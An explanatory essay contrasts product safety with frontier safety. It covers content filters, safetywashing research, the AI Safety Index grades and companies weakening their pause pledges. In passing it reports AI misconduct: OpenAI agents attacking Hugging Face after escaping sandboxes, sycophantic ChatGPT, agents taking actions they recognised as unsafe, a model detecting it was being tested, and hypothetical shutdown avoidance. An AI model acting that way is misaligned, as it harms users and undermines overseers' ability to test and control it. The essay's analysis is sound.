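China's chatbot rules count politically acceptable answers as part of safety. American and European companies also use "safety" to mean very different things. A company that says it takes AI safety seriously may mean that its chatbot won't swear at customers, or that it couldn't help anyone start an epidemic.

Product safety is about whether a product harms or offends its users, and whether customers can rely on it. It grew out of trust and safety, the internet industry's name for protecting users from harmful content, abuse and fraud. Frontier safety is about whether a model could enable mass harm or escape human control.

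Product safety and the prevention of catastrophe overlap most when a user asks for something dangerous. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to make nerve gas protects its maker's reputation and also makes a mass killing slightly harder. But a chatbot that knows no chemistry can be rude, and therefore a bad product, without threatening society. A polite, reliable model that is very good at hacking could be an excellent product and still be a serious threat.

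### What filters and policies measure

Companies usually combine several protections. They train a model to refuse some requests, publish a usage policy that tells customers what they may not do, and run filters on the conversation. Meta's *Introducing Purple Llama for Safe and Responsible AI Development* (2023) recommends that developers filter everything that goes into or comes out of a language model. Purple Llama is a collection of free tools for this, and its best-known part is a filter named Llama Guard, which works as follows:

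1. The developer gives Llama Guard a conversation and a list of forbidden categories.
2. The developer specifies whether it should judge the user's message or the chatbot's reply.
3. Llama Guard answers "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, lists the categories violated.
4. The developer's software decides what to do, such as blocking the reply.

Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) built the first version of Llama Guard from a small Llama 2 model and 13,997 example prompts with responses, which Meta's in-house testers had labeled. Only 166 of those prompts fell under guns and illegal weapons, a category that also included biological and chemical agents, compared with 3,915 under criminal planning.

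The Llama Guard 4 filter covers 14 categories, including child sexual exploitation, defamation and "indiscriminate weapons." One category includes attempts to break out of the isolated environment in which code runs, which is similar to what OpenAI's agents did before they attacked Hugging Face. In Meta's own English-language tests, reported on Nvidia's page for the filter, it caught 69% of unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 11% of acceptable ones.

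| Tool | What it checks | What a good score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Text and images, in 14 categories | The filter usually agrees with Meta's content policy |
| CyberSec Eval, also in Purple Llama | How often a model suggests insecure code or helps with cyberattacks | The model writes safer code and refuses more attackers |
| Mistral's moderation service | Text in nine categories, including hate, self-harm, personal data and medical advice | The filter usually agrees with Mistral's categories |
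| Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety | Hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, each with a severity score | The filter finds these kinds of content and ranks how bad they are |

None of these tools measures what a model could do for an attacker who got around its safeguards. Early on there were also gaps in more ordinary security. Willison complained that the Purple Llama materials mentioned prompt injection only once, and described it incorrectly. (In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or email so that an AI reading it will follow them.)

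Microsoft's 2022 responsible AI standard sets 17 goals for matters such as fairness, privacy and reliability. Teams have to assess a system's likely effects on people. Systems with sensitive uses, such as those that could deny someone a job or a loan, get an extra review. The standard mostly measures whether teams followed a careful process. Microsoft also sells a tool that checks whether a chatbot's answers are supported by the customer's own documents, which matters a lot to companies that want to use AI for legal or medical records.

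Child protection is a rare area where nearly everybody agrees. In April 2024 Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and several other companies promised the nonprofit Thorn that they would keep child sexual abuse material out of their training data and test their models for the ability to produce it.

### One model in two reviews

Suppose Meta has a new model that can help with a dangerous biology task and occasionally insults its users. Meta is a useful example because it has published a fairly detailed account of how it reviews models.

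In the product review, Meta would run thousands of scenarios designed to make the model misbehave, count the failures and try to reduce them. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes this kind of testing against the company's long-standing policies on violence, child safety and crime. Llama Guard 4 would flag an insult about somebody's race or religion as hate. Calling a user an idiot fits none of its standard categories, but Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* explains that developers can add their own categories. Product teams would then have to show in a companywide launch review that they had reduced the risks enough. Insults could delay the launch, but it would probably go ahead if the model still insulted users occasionally.

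This review would also cover the biology problem, by checking whether the model refuses dangerous requests. Meta's Muse Spark did well by that standard, refusing 98% of requests on one bioweapons benchmark, as Fortune reported.

The frontier review usually starts with a version of the model that has no safeguards, so how often the finished product refuses doesn't matter at this stage. Experts try to get dangerous help from the model, and Meta may run uplift studies, which compare what people can do with and without it. In one scenario in Meta's framework, a small group with little or moderate skill succeeds at complex biological work. Testers can also measure what a model tends to do when given dangerous options. For Muse Spark, Meta used a benchmark with 5,874 such scenarios, described in University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model*. Models often chose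 high-risk tools under pressure, even when they lacked the ability to use them, though Muse Spark did so less than other leading models.

Meta's chief AI officer or its director of alignment and risk then decides on the release. Substantial help with the biology scenario would block the release unless Meta had proven safeguards. The insults wouldn't affect the risk level.

Product filters help here, but how much depends on how persistent the attacker is. Suppose the finished model refuses 98% of dangerous requests and a filter catches 69% of the bad replies that remain. Only about 0.6% of attempts would then succeed. An attacker who made 50 independent attempts would have a 27% chance of at least one success, compared with 64% without the filter. Real attempts aren't independent, and the company might ban the user before the fiftieth. Still, a success rate that is excellent when users are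 asking for insults could be unacceptable when they are asking about pathogens.

### Alignment as helping each person

In his August 2026 essay, Mark Zuckerberg defines alignment as "ensuring that agents share a person's goals and values, not our company's." He complains that most labs use alignment to enforce one set of values on everybody, and cites a model that refused to help with a letter to prospective parents at a school on the grounds that standardized testing is unethical. He still allows for "important legal and safety boundaries."

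In Meta's essay, Zuckerberg then argues that widespread use would show that developers have succeeded. People won't give sensitive tasks to agents they don't trust, he reasons, and they won't trust agents that act against their interests. So if billions of people are "using and scrutinizing" personal agents, "we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests."

The definition has some appeal, since an agent that lectures its user or secretly works for somebody else is a bad agent. But adoption shows only that people believe their agents serve them, or find them useful enough to put up with. Platformer points out that billions of people use Meta's apps, yet New Mexico has designated the company a public nuisance over the dangers those apps pose to children.

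Users can also like an agent for bad reasons. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter people and endorse their bad ideas. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up ratings to the training, and people in its trials seemed to like the new version. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, after many users complained. This partly supports Zuckerberg's view, since users caught a problem that OpenAI had missed in its own tests, but they caught it because flattery is easy to see.

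Rare failures are much harder for users to notice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a billion people each give their agents ten tasks a day, and one task in ten billion ends in disaster. About one disaster would happen each day worldwide, but a typical user's agent would have only about a 1 in 2.7 million chance of causing one in a year, so almost everyone would be happy with the agent. If the disaster were an emptied bank account, the company could learn from the first few cases and fix the flaw, which a laboratory test of a million tasks would almost certainly have missed. That approach would be unacceptable if the disaster were an engineered epidemic, because even one would be too many.

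Copies of the same model might also behave well for years and then all fail at once when they first encounter an unusual situation, such as a real opportunity to avoid shutdown. Tests might not reveal this in advance, since Apollo Research found that Muse Spark recognized that it was being tested more often than any model Apollo had previously observed.

User satisfaction also doesn't measure harm to other people, since an agent that helps a poisoner is perfectly aligned with that user's goals. Zuckerberg's safety boundaries have to prevent such help, so Meta must still impose some values that a user may reject. The adoption test also doesn't cover the system he fears most. He writes that an AI engaged in recursive self-improvement is "by definition directing and advancing its own goals," so the popularity of personal agents can't show that such an AI is safe.

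Platformer mainly criticizes Zuckerberg for redefining AI safety as a question of who has power, when the more urgent question is whether anyone can control these systems. The best reply is that his plan doesn't need every agent to be perfect, because other agents and institutions could contain the ones that fail. Meta also tests for loss of control, regardless of what the essay emphasizes. The containment argument works reasonably well for isolated failures but poorly for a flaw that millions of agents share.

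### The case for product safety

Product failures are already hurting people. In August 2025 Reuters reported that internal Meta guidelines had allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, and Meta removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. This was clearly wrong, regardless of anyone's views on superintelligence, and a company that can't prevent such failures gives outsiders little reason to trust it with harder problems.

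These harms are also common enough to measure. A company with millions of conversations a day can try a fix and quickly see whether complaints or violations fall. It can't do that with extinction, and has to judge most catastrophic risks from indirect tests.

Many product safety skills also apply to catastrophic risks. People who look for ways around a self-harm policy can learn to do the same with a weapons policy, and monitoring that detects fraud can be adapted to detect hackers. Meta says it now trains its models on the reasons behind its trust and safety rules, so that they can handle situations the rules don't cover. If that works, it could also help in dangerous situations.

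But a model's ability to recognize unsafe actions doesn't reliably predict whether it will avoid them. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that in several benchmarks agents recognized that an action was unsafe and took it anyway. Adding safety instructions to the prompt usually reduced unsafe behavior by only 5 to 10%. Product teams also learn mostly from frequent failures, which prepares them poorly for a failure that must never happen.

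### Safetywashing

Critics worry that companies can present ordinary product improvements as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) defines its title as passing off gains in capability as gains in safety, and tests how easily this could happen. Many of the researchers worked at the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns on extreme risks.

They started with a table of scores, B, with a row for each chat model and a column for each of a dozen or so capability tests, such as math and general knowledge. After putting the columns on a common scale, they found the weighting of the tests along which the models differed most, known as the first principal component, PC₁. Each model *i* then received a single score:

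capability score of model *i* = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This component explained about 71% of the variation among the chat models. Ren and colleagues then calculated the correlation between the models' capability ranking and their ranking on each safety benchmark, where a higher score always meant a safer model. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means they are exactly reversed.

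| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| BBQ Ambiguous | Avoids social stereotypes | −37.3% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
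| WMDP, biology part | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability, so a company could improve its scores on them just by training a bigger model. Ren and colleagues give the example of Google DeepMind, which reported a version of the BBQ bias test as a safety measure. The test's creators had intended that version as a control, and its correlation with capability was 76.8%.

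In the study, most of the bias and jailbreak tests, which are typical product concerns, did not track capability closely, while some tests that researchers use for aligning superhuman AI did. The results therefore don't count against product safety in particular. A safety property that correlates highly with capability will probably improve without special effort, but it can still be important, since a more capable model may really be more truthful.

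The MT-Bench result casts some doubt on Zuckerberg's adoption test. People tend to prefer more capable models, so an agent's popularity may mostly reflect its capability. The more capable models in the study were also more sycophantic.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety tests with the same label often ranked the models quite differently. Accuracy on BBQ, often the only bias result in recent commercial releases, correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a model with a high refusal score can be a worse product. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused Ren and colleagues' data and found that, apart from the jailbreak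 tests, many of the benchmarks that didn't track capability correlated only weakly with one another. Weak correlations may mean that safety consists of many separate properties, or that some of the tests are bad.

Tests of agents have similar problems. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined a benchmark that asks models to judge whether an agent's recorded actions were unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right. If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores:

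F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

With 52.7% of the records unsafe, this comes to 0.69, higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models. On another benchmark, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, one of the weakest models looked the safest of 18. That benchmark counts a failed attempt as safe, so a model can score well because it is incompetent.

These results don't make Llama Guard an example of safetywashing, because a filter that catches more abuse is a real improvement even if the chatbot behind it is just as capable of helping someone make a weapon. A company would mislead readers only if it cited the filter's score as evidence about that ability. Meta's 2026 report on Muse Spark avoids this by covering catastrophic risks first and treating content safety separately.

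Ren and colleagues want developers to report how closely scores on each new safety test track capability. Another check is to compare the same model with and without a safeguard, which keeps its underlying capability roughly constant. But they warn that researchers tend to abandon such controls once a benchmark becomes popular.

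## Whether skeptical companies invest less in safety

Companies almost never publish their safety budgets or staff numbers. Scores on many safety benchmarks don't show how much effort a company puts into safety either, because they track capability. Outsiders therefore have to rely on research papers, safety policies, test reports and expert opinion. Companies whose leaders dismiss the danger do badly by most of these measures, but so do some companies whose leaders are very worried, and there are too few companies to tell how much the leaders' beliefs matter.

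### Money and staff

For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on nine AI companies, the Future of Life Institute asked each company how many technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Five companies returned the survey, but only Z.ai gave a number, "10+". Its team works on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from getting around safeguards. OpenAI listed eight teams and projects without saying how many people worked on them.

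Companies are more willing to publicize their grants for outside safety research than their internal safety spending. In February 2026 OpenAI committed $7.5 million to a fund for independent alignment research, and a Google DeepMind fund distributes $5 million to $15 million a year to outside safety researchers. These are small sums for companies that spend billions on computing power, and they are not evidence of how much the companies spend on safety internally.

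Promises about internal spending are hard to check. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence. It dissolved the team responsible for this work less than a year later, and people familiar with the team told Fortune that the team had never received that share.

### Counting safety papers

In 2024 Delaney, Guest and Williams mapped the safety research that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published. The heads of all three companies had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, so the study couldn't show whether companies led by skeptics publish less safety research.

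A newer count covers all nine companies in the Index. The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman collected papers that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misuse or misaligned AI, and the Future of Life Institute extended the collection to the end of May 2026. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published 114 (90%) of the 127 papers since 2023. Meta published nine, Alibaba four, and the other four companies none.

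Counts like this are crude because a short paper counts as much as one that took thirty people a year. Companies may also keep some of their security and monitoring work secret, so a company with a count of zero may still have people working on safety. The trends don't closely follow leaders' opinions either. Anthropic's output rose from 7 papers in 2023 to 20 in 2025, while Google DeepMind's fell from 13 to 9, though there is no sign that Demis Hassabis became less worried in those years.

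### Frameworks, test reports and outside access

Five of the nine companies, including Meta, have published a frontier safety framework; Mistral and the three Chinese companies have not. A framework is a set of promises that the company can usually change. The institute's reviewers also complained that the thresholds were rarely numerical and that OpenAI's leaders could override its safety advisory group.

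Test reports are better evidence because they describe what a company has done. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reported tests of whether their flagship models could deceive people or speed up AI research. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-5.5 try to diagnose 41 real bugs from the company's research experiments. xAI reported only two misalignment tests for Grok 4.1, one of honesty under pressure and one of sycophancy, and the model did worse than its predecessor on both. The Future of Life Institute found no tests of this kind in what DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral had published about their flagship models. None of the nine companies reported an uplift study with human subjects for its flagship model in the Index.

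A company can report good safety testing without having good safety practices. The reviewers put OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly for its broad range of tests and outside testers, but its agents attacked Hugging Face in the same month that the Index came out. The reviewers had noticed a relevant weakness in OpenAI's outside testing, which the company told the institute was "only completed after some period of broad internal use."

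Access for outside evaluators is a confusing measure because it partly favors companies that do badly on other measures. Anyone can study an open-weight model from Mistral or DeepSeek more deeply than most closed models, and DeepSeek has also published copies of its models from partway through training. But outsiders get this access only when the model is released, too late for their tests to prevent the release. Closed labs give some evaluators access earlier, but the labs often pay these evaluators and may not disclose whether they are free to publish their findings.

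### The AI Safety Index

For the summer 2026 edition, seven volunteer experts graded the companies on evidence collected up to June 3. The evidence covers 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Each expert gave letter grades in the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters to numbers, with 4.0 for an A and 0 for an F. It averaged the experts' grades in each area and then averaged the six areas.

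The table sets the results beside what each leader has said about the danger.

| Company | Leader's public position | Overall grade, winter 2025 | Overall grade, summer 2026 | Existential safety, summer 2026 | Safety papers since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei: 25% chance that things go very badly | C+ | C+ (2.66) | D+ | 46 |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman: signed the extinction statement, more optimistic since | C+ | C (2.28) | D+ | 28 |
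| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis: signed the extinction statement, unsure how controllable superintelligence will be | C | C (2.01) | D | 40 |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg: sees a grave danger but objects to talk of doom | D | D+ (1.32) | F | 9 |
| Z.ai | Zhang Peng: signed the call to prohibit superintelligence | D | D− (0.88) | F | 0 |
| Alibaba | Eddie Wu: optimistic, rarely discusses extreme risks | D− | D− (0.87) | F | 4 |
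| xAI | Elon Musk: 10% to 20% chance that AI "goes bad" | D | F (0.65) | F | 0 |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng: almost silent | D | F (0.47) | F | 0 |
| Mistral | Arthur Mensch: calls extreme risks science fiction | Not graded | F (0.33) | F | 0 |

The Index doesn't cover Nvidia, Microsoft or Amazon, so it can't show whether Jensen Huang's doubts affect what Nvidia spends.

*AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the previous edition of the Index in December, which covered eight companies. Since then, Meta has risen from sixth place to fourth, and xAI has fallen from fourth to seventh. OpenAI's lower grade means little, because its score is only 0.02 below a C+. Some of the changes may also reflect indicators added to the Index for major incidents and military use. Both belong to the current harms area, where xAI got an F, partly because of reports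 that people had used its model Grok to make sexual images of minors.

No company scored above a D+ for existential safety, and the grades in the previous edition were also all Ds and Fs (Kulp, 2025, *It’s ‘kind of jarring’*). The reviewers thought that even Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had "no explicit safety strategy," and that they beat the rest only because of their research and their support for outside researchers. The existential safety grade is therefore partly another count of papers, so the two columns in the table aren't independent evidence.

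### Objections to the grades

The institute says it relies mostly on what companies disclose, can't verify their claims, and finds it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. It also keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. There is no reason to think a gap as small as that between Z.ai's 0.88 and Alibaba's 0.87 means anything.

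The Index counts some expressions of belief as good practice, which is a more serious problem for comparing belief with investment. One indicator scores how openly a company's leaders discuss catastrophic risk. Another records whether the company endorsed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, which the institute organized. Companies can also gain credit by answering the institute's survey.

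All three of these indicators are in the information sharing area. Averaging the letter grades from the other five areas changes the ranking only slightly, moving Alibaba ahead of Z.ai. But leaders' opinions could also have influenced those grades, since every reviewer received the full evidence, including the leaders' remarks.

The reviewers also tend to be worried about catastrophic AI risk. David Krueger initiated the 2023 extinction statement, Stuart Russell has argued with Yann LeCun about the risk since 2019, and Zeng Yi told the United Nations that AI could cause human extinction. Their concern doesn't make their grades wrong, since someone who thinks a catastrophe is impossible would be an odd choice to judge how well companies prepare for one. But skeptical reviewers would probably have given a higher grade to Mistral, which lost marks for having no plan to control superintelligence.

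The overall grade also covers much besides catastrophic risk, including privacy, watermarks on AI-generated content and protection for whistleblowers. The existential safety grade is more relevant, but six of the nine companies got an F, so it doesn't separate Z.ai, whose chief executive wants superintelligence prohibited, from Mistral, whose chief executive calls extreme risks science fiction.

### A transparency index with different graders

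*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored thirteen developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM, whose leaders are not known for warning about human extinction from AI, scored 95.

xAI scored 14, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* explains that the company shared no information about its training data, the risks of its models or its steps to reduce them. Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani, who helped produce the transparency index, worry less about superintelligence than the Future of Life Institute does. So xAI's poor marks don't depend on graders who share Musk's fears.

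The transparency index measures openness more than safety, including disclosures about training data and environmental effects. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, developers that sell to other businesses are considerably more transparent, probably because business customers ask more questions. That may explain IBM's score better than its leaders' views on AI risk do.

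### Worried leaders with poor grades

Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014, and in 2026 he told jurors in his lawsuit against Altman that it "could kill us all." Yet the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at his company xAI. The company's safety framework includes some numerical thresholds, which is more than most rivals offer, but no procedure linking them to decisions about release. In 2024 xAI gave up its legal status as a benefit corporation, a company with a stated duty to society, but it still claimed that status in court as late as May 2025.

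One possible explanation is that xAI started years behind its rivals. Another is that Musk regards having his own lab as the main safety measure. He has also predicted that AI, rather than people, will be in charge in the long term, and someone who considers that outcome inevitable has less reason to pay for preventing it. Or his warnings may have little influence on how he runs the company.

Zhang Peng of Z.ai signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, but Z.ai has published neither a safety framework nor a plan for keeping advanced AI under control. The company told the institute that it has an internal plan and that the field is changing too fast to publish one. No leader of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind signed the call, although 15 employees of those companies did.

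### Anthropic's dropped commitment

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay releases whenever its models became too capable for its safety measures. It weakened this commitment in Version 3.0, published in February 2026, and now promises to delay development as needed only while it believes it has "a significant lead." The company argued that the risk of catastrophe depends on what several developers do, so strict measures by one of them could be counterproductive. This resembles the reasoning of a hypothetical executive who keeps building because a less careful rival would otherwise take the lead.

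The new policy is stricter in some respects. Anthropic will publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and an outside reviewer must examine any report that covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. The public should therefore learn more about the dangers, but Anthropic is less obliged to stop when it finds one.

Other companies with worried leaders have made similar changes. In the first version of its framework, Google DeepMind wrote that it "would put on hold" further work if a model became dangerous before safety measures were ready. In the second version, the response "may involve" a hold, and later versions contain no such commitment. OpenAI says it may relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. The reviewers also criticized Meta for weakening its commitments, though the changes to its framework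 are harder to judge. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to weaken before governments have replaced it with anything durable.

If every company will pause only when its rivals do, none of them has to pause first. Amodei's public warnings became sharper in the same period, so competition, rather than a loss of belief in the danger, most likely caused Anthropic's change. Skeptical companies had fewer commitments to weaken, because Mistral and DeepSeek never published a framework that could have included a promise to pause.

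### How little a correlation can prove

A rank correlation measures how closely the ranking of leaders by worry matches the ranking of their companies by grade. It is 1 if the rankings match exactly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Suppose Amodei, Altman, Hassabis, Musk and Zhang each get a 3 for publicly treating extinction or loss of control as a serious possibility, Zuckerberg gets a 2, and Wu and Mensch each get a 1. Liang has said too little to classify, which leaves eight companies. With eight, the correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, meaning that unrelated orderings would produce one that strong, in either direction, less than 5% of the time.

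| Coding of the leaders | Companies | Rank correlation with overall grade | Needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 8 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Musk changed from 3 to 1 | 8 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| As above, with Liang's silence counted as 1 | 9 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

Recoding Musk alone turns a weak result into a strong one. There is even an argument for doing it, because xAI as a company says almost nothing about extreme risks, and someone could reasonably score the company's statements instead of its owner's. But a result that depends on one such decision is not worth much. With the original coding, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.9. (Because several leaders have the same score, all these figures are approximate.)

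Even a correlation of 0.85 wouldn't show that belief causes investment. The three companies that got an F overall, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, all started in 2023, and the others are all older. Young companies have had less time to hire safety researchers and write papers, so age explains the failing grades at least as well as belief does. Age could also explain why xAI failed even though Musk has warned about catastrophic risk.

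A company's size and distance from the frontier matter too. The reviewers applied the same standards to startups as to Google DeepMind, which is backed by one of the world's richest companies. A company with weaker models also has less reason to test them for the most dangerous abilities. A company's work may also shape its leaders' beliefs, because people who work on the most capable models see more alarming behavior and may become worried. At Anthropic, it is hard to separate the leader's beliefs from the company, since its founders left OpenAI partly over safety.

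Following the same company over time avoids some of these problems. Meta's grade improved after Alexandr Wang took over its AI work, which fits the idea that leaders' beliefs matter. But California's law on catastrophic risks took effect in the same period, and Meta was catching up with the frontier. Anthropic and Google DeepMind kept the same leaders and still weakened their promises to pause.

Worried leaders run companies at both ends of the ranking, but no company with a dismissive leader got better than a D−. This is consistent with worry being necessary but not sufficient for serious investment in safety. With only two or three dismissive or silent leaders in the sample, though, the pattern could easily be a coincidence.

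### Rules that may narrow the differences

Governments are starting to require some of the things that companies used to do voluntarily.

| Rule | Who it covers | Main duties | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX | Form an internal safety team and hire outside auditors | By December 31, 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days | Since January 2026 |
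| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | From January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Undergo an independent audit every year | Audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Developers of models with systemic risk | Test for and reduce severe risks, and report serious incidents | Fines possible since August 2026 |

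Companies signed the accord with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Reuters reported on December 3 that six of them had agreed to the year-end deadline. The accord could make the biggest difference at xAI, which SpaceX bought in February, because the accord calls for the kind of team that the institute's reviewers couldn't find there. It also covers Nvidia, even though Huang calls extinction warnings nonsense. But it is voluntary, and the minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, so auditors may start work a month before those standards exist.

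Developers can be penalized for breaking these laws. According to The Paypers, a payments news site, New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation. The Next Web reports that the European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the Future of Life Institute, California and New York also require a developer to notify an authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

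These rules should help the weakest American companies most, because Anthropic and OpenAI already do much of what they require. DeepSeek and Mistral, which have the two lowest grades, are outside the accord, though the EU's rules apply to Mistral.

As publishing a safety framework becomes compulsory, having one will be weaker evidence of what a company's leaders believe. Companies will still choose how many people work on alignment, whether to run uplift studies, and whether to set numerical limits that would stop a release. If they disclosed those choices, comparing them would give better evidence of whether skeptical leaders invest less in safety.

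## Business interests behind leaders' views on risk

A company's age and market position may explain its safety work better than its leader's beliefs do, and may also help explain those beliefs. Jensen Huang, Mark Zuckerberg and Arthur Mensch run companies that could lose money if governments acted on warnings of catastrophe. Critics of Dario Amodei's company say it profits from issuing such warnings.

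### What the skeptics' companies stand to lose

Nvidia took in about $216 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, roughly 90% of it from data centers. AI companies buy its chips because they expect to train and sell larger models, so a coordinated slowdown in AI development would threaten Nvidia's revenue. If a slowdown postponed a tenth of data-center orders, Nvidia would take in about $19 billion less in a year. Huang and Amodei also have a narrower conflict over chip exports to China. Anthropic wants tighter controls on exports of advanced chips, while Huang has campaigned against such controls. Export controls led Nvidia to write off $4.5 billion in the spring of 2025.

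Some responses to AI risk would benefit Nvidia, though. Huang wants labs to put much more computing power into evaluation, which would increase chip sales. Nvidia also agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, so it gains when Anthropic does well, even though Huang objects to Anthropic's warnings.

Meta's interest is less direct because the company mostly sells advertising, $59.36 billion of it in the second quarter of 2026. Better models help Meta choose ads and keep people on its apps, so it gains if good models are cheap and common, and loses if a few rivals can charge a lot for them or keep them private. Giving Llama away served that interest. The marketing news site PPC Land counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in Zuckerberg's August essay and none of "advertising".

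A ban on more powerful models would not affect most of Meta's current advertising, but it would endanger the company's spending on future models. Meta's capital spending that quarter was $31.08 billion, more than half of its advertising revenue, leaving only $784 million of free cash flow. Investors will tolerate this spending only if they expect Meta to be free to use what it builds.

Mistral sells models and custom systems to companies and governments, many of which want to run AI on their own computers. If a law made developers responsible for everything people did with a model after its release, a company that keeps its models on its own servers could monitor customers and cut them off. Mistral couldn't do that with weights it had already published, so the law might end part of its business.

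Positions in September 2026 roughly followed these interests. Martindale (2026), in *AI leaders clash over safety fears*, reported that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI wanted outside governance, while supporters of open weights were far less keen. Zhang Peng and Elon Musk are exceptions. Zhang's company, Z.ai, publishes open weights and trails the American labs, yet he signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. Musk warns about extinction although xAI started years behind its competitors. Leaders' beliefs could also shape their business interests, since someone who already thinks AI is fairly harmless is more likely to found a company that gives models away.

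Nor can a simple wish to sell more AI explain the disagreement, because Amodei and Sam Altman have that interest too.

### The charge against those who warn

Yann LeCun's advice on AI forecasts is "Don't listen to CEOs," because they have "a vested interest" in making their products sound powerful. LeCun was mainly discussing predictions of mass unemployment, on which he would rather hear from economists, according to *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’* (Angelo, 2026). He also complained that talk of extinction was depressing some high school students.

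The advice is sensible, but it doesn't settle the argument about extinction, because people other than the chief executives also disagree about the risk. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell warn about it, while Arvind Narayanan and Michael I. Jordan doubt it. LeCun also has products to promote, since he founded a company that is trying to replace language models.

Huang goes further but is less specific. He said the people making end-of-the-world claims "must be doing it for ulterior reasons," then added that he didn't know their motives (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). His one specific suggestion was that they are "asking to be relieved of the laws we do have." That suggestion has some merit, because companies that agreed to slow down together would want protection from antitrust suits, but someone who sincerely feared a race would want the same protection.

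Amodei has answered these charges at least twice. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (The News International, 2026) reports that in June 2026 he blamed short social media clips for the impression that his warnings were a marketing stunt, and said he always discusses possible solutions. That exchange was also mostly about jobs. On September 29, Huang and other executives questioned him privately at a White House lunch, and he replied that it was important to be honest, according to the Wall Street Journal account cited in *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House* (Stan, 2026).

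Altman and Amodei expressed concern about AI risk before their companies existed, so the concern can't have begun as advertising for their companies' products. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before he helped launch OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In 2016, more than four years before Anthropic existed, Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on how AI systems might cause accidents. They could still be exaggerating the risk now.

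### Regulatory capture

A more serious accusation is that the leading labs want regulatory capture, in which established companies shape rules to protect themselves from competitors. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation for this reason. One way rules can protect large companies is by imposing costs that smaller ones struggle to bear. If obeying a law costs every developer $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue will spend 0.04% of it on compliance, while one with $100 million will spend 20%. The New York Post story *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) quotes the former diplomat James Andrew Lewis as saying, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors."

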